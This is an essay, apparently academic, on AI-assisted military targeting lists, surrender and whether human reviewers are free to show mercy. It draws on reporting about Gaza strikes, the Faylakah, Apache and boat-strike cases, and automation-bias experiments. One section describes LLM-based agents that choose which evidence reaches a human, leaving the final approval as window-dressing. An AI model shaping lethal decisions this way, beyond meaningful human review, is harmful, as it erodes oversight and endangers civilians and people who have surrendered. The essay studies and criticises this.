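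The case for nomination is that it may be the last time anyone considers whether the man should be a target at all. The tracker, the officer who receives the alert and the pilot can each assume that he should be, and turn to finding and hitting him.

The delay is best counted from the last time someone who could stop the strike looked for a reason to stop it, rather than from approval or launch. In Sparrow's torpedo example, the officer looks and fires at nearly the same moment, so counting from either gives the same result. With a list, the two can be days apart. Suppose a drone crew watches the man for an hour on Thursday and can call off the strike. The count then starts on Thursday, however long he has been on the list. If nobody reconsiders him after Tuesday's review, it starts on Tuesday. And if the reviewer on Tuesday only listened for a man's voice, it starts on Monday or earlier,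 when someone collected the data behind the score. An army that wants to count from launch should therefore have to show that somebody looked again.

The facts behind a strike also differ in age. On the night of the strike, the man's location may be nine hours old. The number of people in his house may be older. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that the army had files on most potential targets in Gaza, including homes, that gave the likely civilian deaths in advance. It is possible that nobody has ever checked whether the man is wounded.

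Sparrow notes that the risk of hitting someone who has surrendered does not rise in proportion to time, because his captors will eventually take him away. But a deserter who has gone back to his family, or a wounded man lying at home in enemy territory, stays where the tracker can find him, and the number of such people on an old list keeps growing.

The size of the list also matters. Sparrow argues that the more targets a weapon might strike, the greater the chance that one of them has surrendered. If one listed man in a thousand deserted for good or suffered a disabling wound each day (an invented rate), then after a week a list of 40 would probably include no such men, but a list of 37,000 would include about 260. The risk to each man is the same on both lists, but a few officers could telephone their sources about 40 men in a day or two, which they could not do for 37,000.

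Sparrow also considers requiring a human controller's permission before every attack, which closely resembles list-based approval. He grants that the weapon would then not need to recognise surrender, but raises the practical objections that the link to the controller may fail or the battle may move too fast. He has in mind a weapon that has found its target and cannot fire until the controller agrees, so the permission comes just before the attack. Under list-based approval, a reviewer who gives permission on Tuesday for a strike on Thursday cannot vouch for what happens in between.

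### At home, at night

Sparrow analyses surrender as a set of intentions. The fighter intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, intends others to see this, and intends to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent. A sleeping man can't form any of these intentions. Even awake, he would have nobody to signal to, because he doesn't know that an aircraft is coming. A soldier remains a lawful target while he sleeps, so he can be struck at night when he can do nothing to change his legal position.

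His situation also has several of the features that moved Walzer's soldiers to hold fire. At 5 a.m. he is probably undressed, unarmed and next to his wife, and the pilot is unlikely to see any of it. With "Where's Daddy?", a man's return to his children prompted the army to attack. A., another officer who spoke to +972, said that the army bombed Hamas operatives at home "as a first option" because this was much easier than hitting them during military activity. The military responds that Hamas fights from inside civilian buildings. The officers agreed that it often does, but said that no military activity took place in the homes they were talking about.

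Some of the staff apparently heard what went on in these homes. Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026), an essay by the film's directors, describes an officer who knew in real time, in hundreds of cases, that a family was going about its ordinary life, with a man talking to his wife, a television programme playing, someone praying or a baby crying. He gave the order to bomb them anyway, and when the directors asked why, he said the aim was to destroy.

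If the essay is accurate, this officer, like Orwell, glimpsed a fellow creature and had the power to let him live, but it made no difference. One anonymous man's explanation, retold by directors who set out to prove that the killing was deliberate, cannot show how most of his colleagues reacted. But it is a reason not to assume that a microphone or a better camera would have produced mercy, since hearing a baby cry gives someone a reason to hold fire only if he is still open to such reasons.

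Strikes on homes at night continued in 2026. In July, an attack without warning at about 2 a.m. killed a couple and their four children in Gaza City, according to Democracy Now!'s *Israeli Drone Strike Kills Family of 6 in Gaza City* (2026). In September, a strike at about the same hour killed a sleeping couple and their two daughters in Beit Lahia, according to UNN's *Israel struck a house in Gaza*, citing the Associated Press. The military said the September strike had killed a militant involved in attacks on its forces. Neither report links the strike it describes to software.

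### Sleeping soldiers in older wars

Armies have long killed soldiers in their sleep. Gunners who shell camps before dawn and bomber crews who hit barracks cannot see whether a particular man is wounded or has lost the will to fight. If a soldier asleep in a barracks has no claim to a chance to surrender, it is hard to see why a fighter asleep at home should. Using a list might even be an improvement, because it identifies one man as the target, whereas a barrage would kill everyone in the building.

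This reply seems correct about surrender. A man asleep in a shelled barracks can't surrender either, so a man struck at home from a list loses no chance to surrender that the other had. But the list can remove a protection from people who have left the fight without surrendering to anyone. A barracks houses people who are still serving. A soldier who deserts is no longer there when the shells land, and a badly wounded one has probably gone to hospital, so both avoid the barrage without having to signal to the enemy. A list is used to target a particular person wherever he is. A fighter who leaves the war and goes home has done what would have saved him from the artillery, but his arrival there triggers the alert.

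The delay between approval and impact is the main thing that list-based approval adds, and it does not depend on AI. An army with a card index and enough informants could hunt people in their homes, and Israel did so in earlier wars, although only for a few dozen senior men at a time. Software made it possible to do the same to thousands. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's report that by 10 November 2023 it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That total includes buildings and tunnels as well as people, but at more than 400 targets a day it would have been difficult to confirm by hand that each man was still at home.

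Lists of places go out of date too. Air force personnel told The Independent that the Israeli military regularly struck sites in Gaza on intelligence that could be more than a year old, with no real-time check for civilians. A disused barracks may have become a shelter for displaced families. A barrage is therefore safer than a list for a soldier who has left the site, but not for the civilians now living there.

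Trackers also have a harder time than gunners using the excuse that they cannot look inside. A force that learns from a man's daughter, without her realizing it, that he is home can also learn from her that he has been in bed for a week with a stomach wound.

Night raids are a poor example for defenders of bombing, because raiders see the man in person. They may shoot him, but they can see whether he reaches for a rifle or raises his hands, and they are there to take him prisoner if he surrenders. A raid is more dangerous for the attackers than bombing, and they accept that risk partly so they can see what he does before deciding whether to fire.

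### Warnings by telephone and on the roof

Waking the man would give him a chance to act. Article 57 of the Protocol requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Israel has at times warned residents to leave before bombing a house, either by telephoning them or by first dropping a small munition on the roof, a practice known as roof knocking.

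People who are warned of a strike may not all leave. In July 2014 the Israeli military warned residents of the Khan Younis home of the family of Odeh Kaware, a Hamas commander. Local people told BuzzFeed News that they saw some of the family leave while others appeared to go up to the roof to shield the building (*Israel Says Death Of Eight Members Of The Kaware Family*). An F-16 then fired a missile that destroyed the house, and eight people died. The military called it a "tragic mistake" and said that the residents had not heeded the warning, according to The Forward (*Israel ‘Pinpoint’ Strikes Kill Mostly Gaza Innocents*).

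In that case the military described the home itself as the legitimate target. If Kaware had been inside and left with everyone else, he could have gone on fighting, and the army would still have achieved its stated aim. A warning makes much less sense when the attacker wants to kill a particular man. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed several occupied buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill a Hamas commander in a tunnel beneath them. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays a Haaretz interview in which a veteran who took part said they had not started an evacuation because they wanted to kill the commander before he could get away. People on a kill list are therefore among those least likely to get a warning.

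A fighter who receives a warning does not surrender just by leaving the house. If he runs down the street after a warning munition hits the roof, he may be fleeing, which does not protect him. The warning gives him no way to communicate a surrender, so if he comes out with his hands up, someone must be watching the door and able to stop the next bomb.

In February 2026 an Israeli officer telephoned Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old Lebanese man who worked as a liaison between Hezbollah and the people of his village. An Israeli drone had been circling over him all day. The officer asked whether he wanted to die with those around him or alone, according to relatives interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026). Turmus said "Alone" and hung up. Israel killed him that day. It said he had been working on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure,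 while his family described him as a former fighter who now had an administrative role.

As a warning, the call may have saved Turmus's relatives. But the officer could also have used it to tell Turmus to walk to a certain crossroads with his hands raised and wait, and Turmus could have agreed or refused. According to the family, the officer offered him only a choice about who else would die. Collecting Turmus from the crossroads would have been difficult without troops nearby. Still, an army that can phone its target minutes before killing him can't say that distance left it no way to hear him surrender.

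A telephone call would help the man with the stomach wound less. If he is conscious, he might be able to explain that he cannot move, and an officer would have to decide whether to believe him. If he is unconscious, he cannot answer, and from the air he would look the same as someone who had chosen to stay.

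## Whether a reviewer is free in practice to refuse

If an officer telephones a listed man and hears that he is too badly wounded to move, the strike ought to stop, but whether it does depends on what the officer is free to do. Shany and Shereshevsky require only a minimal freedom to refuse. They object to autonomous weapons because nobody can choose to hold fire once the attack is under way, but they think someone who approves a machine's recommendations still has that choice. They think so even if such people defer heavily to the machine, an assumption they call questionable.

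### Why decision support might escape the objection

People presumably defer to targeting software because they believe it identifies lawful targets better than they do. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that they objected to autonomous weapons because of the lost choice to spare someone whom the law permits one to kill, not because of mistakes in identifying targets. A reviewer who accepts the software's classification of a man as a fighter can still decide to let him live.

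They also say they require only the formal ability to choose, however much pressure a person is under. Soldiers in battle face heavy pressure from comrades and superiors, sometimes to commit crimes, and courts still hold them responsible for what they do. A reviewer who feels compelled to agree with the software also still has the ability to overrule it, so the person named on his screen has some hope of being spared.

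They don't claim that the software is accurate enough or that humans can check it properly, and they accept that its legality depends mostly on those things. They think their distinction explains much of the moral intuition against autonomous weapons, and the public seems to draw a line in roughly the same place. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how much the machine did by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But a respondent who reads that a human makes the decision can't know how much that human gets to decide.

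### Sparing a man the file says nothing about

Deciding that a man is a lawful target is separate from deciding to kill him. Similarly, a judge who accepts a jury's guilty verdict still has to choose a sentence, and accepting the verdict does not oblige her to be harsh. But she usually learns about the offender's age, health and history before sentencing, because the verdict covers none of that. If she knew only that he was guilty, she could still be lenient, but she could not base that leniency on his being nineteen or dying.

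A reviewer with only a name, a score and a recording of a man's voice is in a similar position to the pilot who has only coordinates. The reviewer may not want to kill whoever else is in the house. That is a good reason to refuse and may save the man's life, but it is a reason to spare his family, and nothing in front of the reviewer is a reason to spare the man himself.

Deferring to the machine about who is a lawful target also makes the reviewer less likely to find a reason to hold fire. Orwell was looking for someone to shoot, which is why he saw that the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers. An analyst who reads a man's messages to check whether he is a fighter may discover that he is sixteen, or that his commander has threatened to kill his brother. If the analyst accepts the program's classification instead, he has no reason to open the messages. In principle he has handed over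 only the decision about who is a lawful target and can still decide whether to hold fire, but reading the messages would have informed both decisions.

Shany and Shereshevsky can reply that none of this affects their argument, since they accept a reviewer's refusal even if it is made on a whim.

### The reviewer and the lottery

If a whim is enough reason to refuse, a reviewer who refuses one entry in a hundred on a whim seems no better than the lottery discussed earlier, in which a machine spares one lawful target in a hundred at random.

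Shany and Shereshevsky's best reply would be that the lottery's restraint is "pre-scripted", as they say of any restraint programmed into a machine. Somebody wrote the rule beforehand, and nobody can depart from it once the weapon is on its way. The reviewer, however, could refuse this entry, the next ten, or every entry until his superiors remove him, even if he has never refused one before.

Defenders of the formal choice could add that people can ask the reviewer why he approved an entry, and can blame him if his answer is bad. It would make no sense to blame a random number. On this view, the formal choice has value because it makes the approval somebody's act, regardless of how likely he is to refuse.

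This separates the reviewer from the lottery, but it makes the argument depend on responsibility, which usually takes more than a formal choice. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, relieves a soldier of responsibility for a war crime committed under orders if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. His responsibility therefore depends on what he knew as well as on what he could have done. A reviewer whose screen showed him only a score has a better excuse than one who could have opened the file and did not bother.

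The comparison with soldiers is also limited because courts convict soldiers of killings that the law forbids, not of failing to spare enemies they were entitled to kill. Criminal responsibility is therefore good evidence that a soldier under pressure can refuse an unlawful order, but not that he can refuse a lawful one, which mercy would require.

### Refusing without finding a mistake

An order to strike a lawful target is normally a lawful order, and a subordinate may be punished for refusing it. The law leaves a commander free not to attack, subject to orders from his own superiors, but his subordinates have that freedom only to the extent that he allows it.

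Shany and Shereshevsky's definition of control counts only people who can intervene during the engagement, which fits strikes from a list poorly. The commander who approves the list has the most freedom to drop a name, but he may finish days before the bomb falls. The pilot is present during the strike but has less freedom to refuse because he is under orders.

A reviewer who is not the commander may be able to refuse a strike only on limited grounds. An officer on an American targeting board can say that an entry does not meet the commander's criteria or the law. If it meets both and he is still reluctant to see the man killed, he would have to raise that with the commander as a personal request. If a system gives reviewers only two buttons, "valid" and "invalid", they have no way to record that they would like to spare a valid target.

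A reviewer who wants to show mercy could pretend to doubt that the man on the list is a fighter. Soldiers have probably recorded some acts of mercy as bad visibility or a jammed rifle. The pretence is harder to keep up when a program has given the man a score of 92, because a superior can ask what the reviewer noticed that the program missed. Also, if the army uses rejected entries to correct its software, it will treat the act of mercy as evidence that the man was not a fighter, and the program may then overlook real fighters who resemble him.

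A reviewer who doubts an entry may still find that refusing it takes more effort than approving it. Suppose he can approve an entry with a click, but must write a paragraph to reject it and defend the paragraph at a meeting. He has the authority to do either, but after ten hours on shift he will be tempted to reject only the worst cases and to approve a man about whom he has only a slight misgiving.

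### Quotas and routine

A quota discourages reviewers from refusing. The best-known example is the American body count in Vietnam, which *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes as a mandate to kill as many suspected enemies as possible. Defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, ran the war by numbers, and his staff took a higher count of enemy dead as a sign of victory. American troops classified people so crudely that anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes was a potential enemy. Wayne Smith, an army medic, said the system created an incentive for death and wrecked the soldiers' values.

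The pressure to produce numbers existed in Vietnam without modern target lists, and having a list does not remove it. One Israeli officer added names to the tracking system because the number of attacks had dropped. Staff can notice that their superiors are counting even when no one has set an official quota.

If a reviewer must approve 60 of 600 candidates by the evening, he can easily refuse any one man because there are plenty of others, but he must then approve a strike on one of them instead. When Orwell held his fire, nobody else died because of it that morning. A quota for the number of files reviewed, rather than approved, would not force this substitution, though it would still limit how long the reviewer could spend on each file.

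Renic and Schwarz are concerned less with such outside pressure on the reviewer than with what systematic killing does to the people who carry it out. They take their account from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's ordinary inhibitions against violence. In authorization, people hand their moral judgment to a legitimate authority that orders or tacitly approves the killing. Routinization divides the killing into repeated tasks, so people have fewer decisions to make and attend to the details of the task instead of its meaning. Dehumanization strips the victims of their standing as people. Kelman thought that it also damaged the killers, who stop seeing themselves as people making choices.

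Renic and Schwarz write about autonomous weapons, but much of what they say about the humans who supervise them would also fit a reviewer. In their account, operators treat the machine as an authority because it seems neutral and cleverer than they are, and they seldom understand how it reached its answer. They have seconds to act on information they cannot check, and they concentrate on carrying out the procedure well.

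A reviewer may start out wondering who the man in each entry is and, a thousand entries later, only listen for a male voice. He still has the same authority, so by the formal standard he is as free to refuse as he was on his first day.

The American drone programme is the example closest to list-based approval. Officials first justified it as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but standards fell as the killing became routine, and by one account the United States spent enormous resources on killing "nobodies". Barack Obama said in 2020 that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had had to impose reforms. An intelligence source said that analysts called a target a "selector" and stopped using his name, which dehumanized people before anyone had asked whether killing them was legitimate.

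Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that this happened mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone crews describe psychological strain and intimacy with their targets. Their other evidence comes from colonial wars, Nazi camps and Vietnam. They chose these cases to show systematic killing at its worst, and say they are not equating them with modern weapons. The cases show that routine can destroy restraint, but not how quickly, or whether this usually happens to an officer reviewing lawful targets.

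Routine can also make people better at the job. Cox, the former military lawyer, said his experience helped him find problems in target files. But he was looking for mistakes, which was what the army wanted him to do. An officer could get better at spotting civilians listed by mistake while losing all curiosity about the men listed correctly, and his superiors would have good reason to call him an excellent reviewer.

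Renic and Schwarz want people who kill to understand the context and consequences of what they do, recognise when they ought to relent, and be able to act on it. Shany and Shereshevsky insist only on the ability to act. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Renic and Schwarz, as in their reply to Heller, do not expect soldiers to meet the standard reliably, only to be capable of it. A jaded reviewer still has that capacity, and something might yet prompt him to use it, though it would have to appear on his screen.

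### Who decides what the reviewer sees

In 1959 the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who had played a minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Eatherly was by then a psychiatric patient, tormented by guilt. Anders told him that people could now serve "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine. Eatherly's conscience had plainly survived the operation, but it troubled him afterwards, when he could no longer refuse to take part.

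Dividing a strike among several people may add less protection than it seems to, because each has a sensible reason to leave refusing to somebody else. Five people who each independently refused one strike in fifty would together stop nearly one in ten, but here the decisions depend on one another. The reviewer knows that a commander will look at the entry after him, the commander knows that a reviewer has already passed it, and the pilot assumes that both have done their jobs.

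Software also takes part, and it acts before the other participants. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again if necessary. In one example, a commander says that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to work out which. The agent searches the sensor data and finds that three cameras picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

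To pursue a commander's goal, the agent has to decide which sensors to redirect, which of two conflicting reports to rely on, and whether it has enough evidence to proceed or should consult a human. It breaks the goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes. It also remembers earlier events, so it may treat two cases differently even though they look identical to the person supervising it. Davidovic argues that this moves initiative and interpretation from people to the software. Unlike Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, an agent of this kind could also choose what to look for.

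It is unclear how far armies have gone in this direction. Davidovic bases much of her discussion on Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, and she knows of no public evidence that it has such an agent at its centre. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the American defence department promises to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

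To answer the objection that a human still makes the final decision, Davidovic describes a prosecutor who charges an innocent man with murder. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor could have declined to sign the papers, but anyone who wants to know why the man was charged will look at what the officer left out. Davidovic concludes that human judgment counts only if it helps to explain the outcome, and that where an agent has selected the evidence, a final human signature is "little more than window-dressing".

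Her story concerns an innocent suspect, but it works at least as well with a guilty one. Suppose he did commit the murder, and the officer doesn't mention that a gang had threatened to kill his children unless he did. The prosecutor may have discretion to bring a lesser charge, but she doesn't use it because she knows of no reason to. She has deferred to the police only about the facts of the crime, just as Shany and Shereshevsky imagine a reviewer deferring only about who is a lawful target, yet she has still lost her chance to be merciful.

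The prosecutor could have asked about an alibi or a motive, though, and if she never did, her own failure is part of the explanation. A reviewer may likewise be able to ask an agent in plain language whether the man is hurt, how old he is, and when anyone last saw him. The answers could leave the reviewer better informed than a bare score does. He would still have to think of the questions, and the agent would select the evidence for its answers too.

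Davidovic's standard suggests that an army could count how often reviewers reject entries. If they approve every entry, their presence does nothing to explain why one man was struck and another was not. The total alone is hard to interpret, since a reviewer with an accurate list should reject few entries as mistaken. For mercy, the relevant count is how often reviewers rejected an entry they believed to be correct.

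### What the experiments measured

Shany and Shereshevsky say that how far people defer to military AI is an open question that researchers have not studied thoroughly. The largest experiment they cite, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

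People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. Random advice would have agreed with them about half the time, so if few of them abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, they gave way in nearly half of all disagreements.

When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20 per cent of the time, those with a little more 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. People followed the human adviser more often than the AI when both were well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still in testing.

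In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, in the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
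| Changed answer after advice, in the discussion of results | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| After advice from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| After advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| After advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| After advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The paper gives two sets of overall rates that do not match, but in both the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, which made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, and suggest their training may be why.

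The practice rounds suggest a simpler explanation. The civilians scored 52 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. The cadets could do the task fairly well. Before concluding that officers resist automation bias, one would want to test them on something they find as hard as the civilians found the aircraft task, such as deciding from phone records whether a man is a fighter.

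In other experiments, people were reluctant to rely on AI. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had. Whyte (2023), who studied elite decisions in cyber conflict, found people readier to rely on AI when it assisted human intelligence work than when an operational decision rested on its information alone. So experts do not always follow a machine's recommendations. A commander may also rely too much on human intelligence officers, as Shany and Shereshevsky observe, and an experiment with no human adviser for comparison would not detect this.

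Overruling a machine can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

All of this research concerns reliance on advice, and none of it measures mercy. The aircraft task has a right answer and ends once participants identify the plane, so they are never asked whether they would spare an enemy. The experts who held back from military action when an AI supplied the analysis may have done so because they doubted the analysis, not because they pitied the enemy.

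The experiments also leave out the organisation. An officer who approves an entry unread because he trusts the program too much shows automation bias. But if his superiors have told him that he need not read it, he is following a policy, and an officer who judged the program's reliability more accurately might do the same. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, a commander decided once how much error to tolerate for thousands of people, and training his reviewers to be sceptical would not have changed that decision.

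*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* comes closer to testing mercy. It describes two experiments in which participants played drone operators. The researchers reminded them that errors could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants classified ambiguous images as showing enemies or civilians, received secretly random advice from an AI, and confirmed or reversed their judgment. They then decided separately whether to fire a missile. Participants could therefore decide that they were looking at enemies and still hold fire, although the images showed nothing about those enemies that might move them to do so.

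Researchers could also show half the participants a detail with no bearing on whether the man is a lawful target, such as that he is carrying his daughter's schoolbag, and see whether they spare him more often. They could then vary how much freedom the participants have. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* describes an experiment of this type, in which military and civilian participants either decided freely whether to give someone a painful shock or acted on orders from an officer or a civilian. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* compares people who give such orders with people who only pass them on. Participants would need more options than killing or not killing, since a reviewer might want to ask for another day. *Robots in the moral loop* criticizes most earlier work on machines and moral decisions for forcing a choice between two options, which leaves out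 the intermediate ones. If participants spared the man with the schoolbag more often when they were free to choose, but not when they had orders or a quota to meet, their choice under orders or a quota would have been little more than formal.

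## What happened when remote attackers could see surrender or helplessness

Unlike a reviewer working from a file, a drone or helicopter crew watching someone live can see raised hands, or a man who cannot stand, while there is still time to hold fire. Military records, news reports and lawmakers' accounts describe several such encounters. In each, it matters what the attackers could see, how long they had, who decided, and whether there was a practical way to take the person prisoner.

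### White flags on Faylakah Island

At the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi troops on Faylakah, an island off Kuwait City, reportedly tried to surrender to a drone. The American battleships *Missouri* and *Wisconsin* used Pioneers, small drones with cameras, to see where their shells were landing. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, the *Missouri* had already wrecked the island's defences when the *Wisconsin*, still over the horizon, sent her drone in low to let the Iraqis know they were about to be shelled. They heard the engine and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The drone's crew called the ship's captain to ask what to do with them.

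The details are doubtful. In another account, the U.S. Navy credits the *Missouri*'s drone and places the event after the cease-fire of 28 February. The National Air and Space Museum credits the *Wisconsin*'s. William Arkin writes in *Drone of the Day* that his book *Unmanned* completely debunks the usual story.

The evidence is better that the garrison signalled to aircraft of some kind and that the Americans responded. The Los Angeles Times' *1,400 Iraqis Seized on Isle Off Kuwait Coast* (1991), printed the day after the capture, reported that men waving white flags had been seen repeatedly from American planes over three or four days. *Al-Wafrah Forest and Faylakah Island*, a passage from Westermeyer's Marine Corps history *Liberating Kuwait*, describes what followed. On 2 March two helicopters with loudspeakers flew over the island, calling on the Iraqis to surrender, and nobody shot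 at the helicopters. The next morning the Iraqis gathered in a compound under white flags. Marines landed at eight, and the Iraqi brigadier general formally surrendered that afternoon. Helicopters carried his roughly 1,400 men to an American warship.

The Americans had days to respond, senior officers made the decisions, and Marines, helicopters and a ship were available to collect the prisoners. The Americans also lost very little by holding fire, because the garrison had no way off the island and the war was over or nearly over. A commander whose own troops were under fire from the same trenches would have had a harder choice.

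The Marines used loudspeakers in the al-Wafrah forest in Kuwait too, but none of the Iraqis there surrendered. Some opened fire, and the Marines answered with air strikes.

### A lawyer's answer in Iraq

On 22 February 2007, an American Apache helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 was chasing two men near Baghdad after a mortar attack. The incident is known from a military log, one of nearly 400,000 that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Channel 4 News could not independently verify the documents, but the Pentagon complained that they were stolen and classified, which suggests it considered them genuine.

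Common Dreams (2010) reproduces the entries in order. The men drove north in a dump truck, the helicopter fired, and they "came out wanting to surrender", then got back into the truck and drove north again. After a lawyer advised that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", the crew received clearance to attack. Their missile missed, and the men ran into a shack. After a further approval, the crew destroyed the shack and killed both men.

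The extracts quoted by Channel 4 News and in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) leave out the entry about getting back into the truck. From those extracts, the crew appear to have killed two men who were standing beside their truck and giving up. The missing entry makes a large difference because it suggests the men may have been escaping, in which case they would have lost their protection.

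The University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Adam Roberts comments on legality of armed forces killing surrendering* records what Roberts, a scholar of international relations, told the Guardian. He called the lawyer's reasoning "dogmatic and wrong", because what matters is whether a surrender is clear, not whether it is made to an aircraft. But he thought the men had called their surrender into question by driving off. The crew could legitimately have suspected that the truck held weapons and that the men would rejoin the fight.

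The attack may therefore have been lawful, though not for the reason the lawyer gave. The crew had noticed something that might have protected the men, and someone consulted a lawyer, but he answered that nobody can surrender to an aircraft. By that reasoning, it made no difference whether the men waited with their hands up or drove away.

The advice also conflicted with the American military's own law of war handbook from 2005, which allowed surrender "by any means that communicates the intent to give up". Mark Ellis, head of the International Bar Association, told Channel 4 News that he thought the advice was wrong, though he was pleased that pilots were getting legal advice during an operation.

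The hours are blanked out in the published entries, so it is unclear how long the crew had to decide. But The Bureau of Investigative Journalism quotes a later entry in which they watched the ruined shack for about 20 minutes before leaving to refuel and rearm, so a shortage of fuel probably did not force them to shoot when they did.

### Taking a prisoner from the air

The lawyer may have meant that a helicopter crew has no way to take two men into custody. An Apache has only two seats, both for its crew, and a drone has none. Nobody on board can search a man, tie his hands or treat his wounds.

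Claude Bruderlein, a specialist in humanitarian policy at Harvard, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the legal protection of someone who surrenders does not depend on whether his enemy can capture him. If it did, an army could escape the duty to accept surrender by sending only aircraft. But the crew and the man surrendering still have to work out what to do next. The two men in the truck may have driven off because they had changed their minds, or because nobody came for them and a helicopter that had just shot at them was still overhead.

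Other crews in Iraq dealt with the problem by waiting. Six weeks earlier, a helicopter attacking people reportedly planting a roadside bomb had fired eight rockets at a truck. Two men got out and surrendered, and ground troops came to detain them. Channel 4 News found another log in which scout helicopter crews chased three men on a motorcycle and killed two. The third surrendered, and the crews kept him in sight until troops arrived. The New York Times counted at least three surrenders to helicopters in the archive that ended without shooting (quoted on the blog Daily Kos, 2010).

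Soldiers surrendered to aircraft before the Iraq War. According to Common Dreams, groups of North Vietnamese soldiers surrendered to American aircraft to escape napalm, and the aircrews radioed the soldiers' positions to troops who could collect them. The military website We Are The Mighty reports that in 1991 a battalion of the same Apache regiment held its fire when Iraqi tank crews showed flags of surrender, so that ground troops could take them prisoner. If that is right, the regiment involved in the 2007 killings had once accepted the kind of surrender that the unit's lawyer later thought impossible.

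Waiting occupies a helicopter that other soldiers may need, and it works only if troops can get to the man before the fuel runs out. But the crew can still fire if he reaches for a weapon or runs, so they give up less by waiting than it may seem.

If no troops can come to take a man prisoner, the attackers may be able to let him go. In March 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported, Americans were disarming many of the Iraqi soldiers they came across and sending them home, and they let some keep their guns. Officials said the Iraqi army was too badly beaten for a few individuals to matter. Releasing the soldiers meant fewer prisoners to house and feed, but it was also a kind of mercy.

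Ukraine has used drones to take prisoners. In late 2022 its armed forces published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone. In footage from near Bakhmut that a Ukrainian brigade released in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured at the drone above him. Its crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he followed it to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 another brigade announced that it had used drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, without sending infantry into the attack.

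The note at Bakhmut went further than the law generally requires. It also gave the soldier an instruction he could obey to show that he meant to surrender, which the men in the dump truck did not have. A drone guiding a prisoner cannot search him, and the prisoner may have to cross open ground where his own side can shoot him.

These accounts come from one side, whose brigades have good reason to publish only the surrenders they accept. United Nations monitors have documented both sides killing captured and surrendering soldiers in the same war, so the footage is a poor guide to what usually happens.

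### Two men on a capsized boat

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was smuggling drugs. The first strike killed nine of the eleven people aboard. The other two climbed onto the part of the capsized hull still afloat. The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a second strike about 45 minutes after the first. It killed both men. Two more missiles sank the wreck.

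One of The Intercept's sources said that after the smoke cleared, the Americans had at least 35 minutes of clear video of the men, no time pressure and no other vessel in the area. But an official told PBS News Hour that the boat was still seaworthy, the men had drugs and communications equipment, and a rescue boat was approaching. He said 30 to 60 minutes passed between the strikes.

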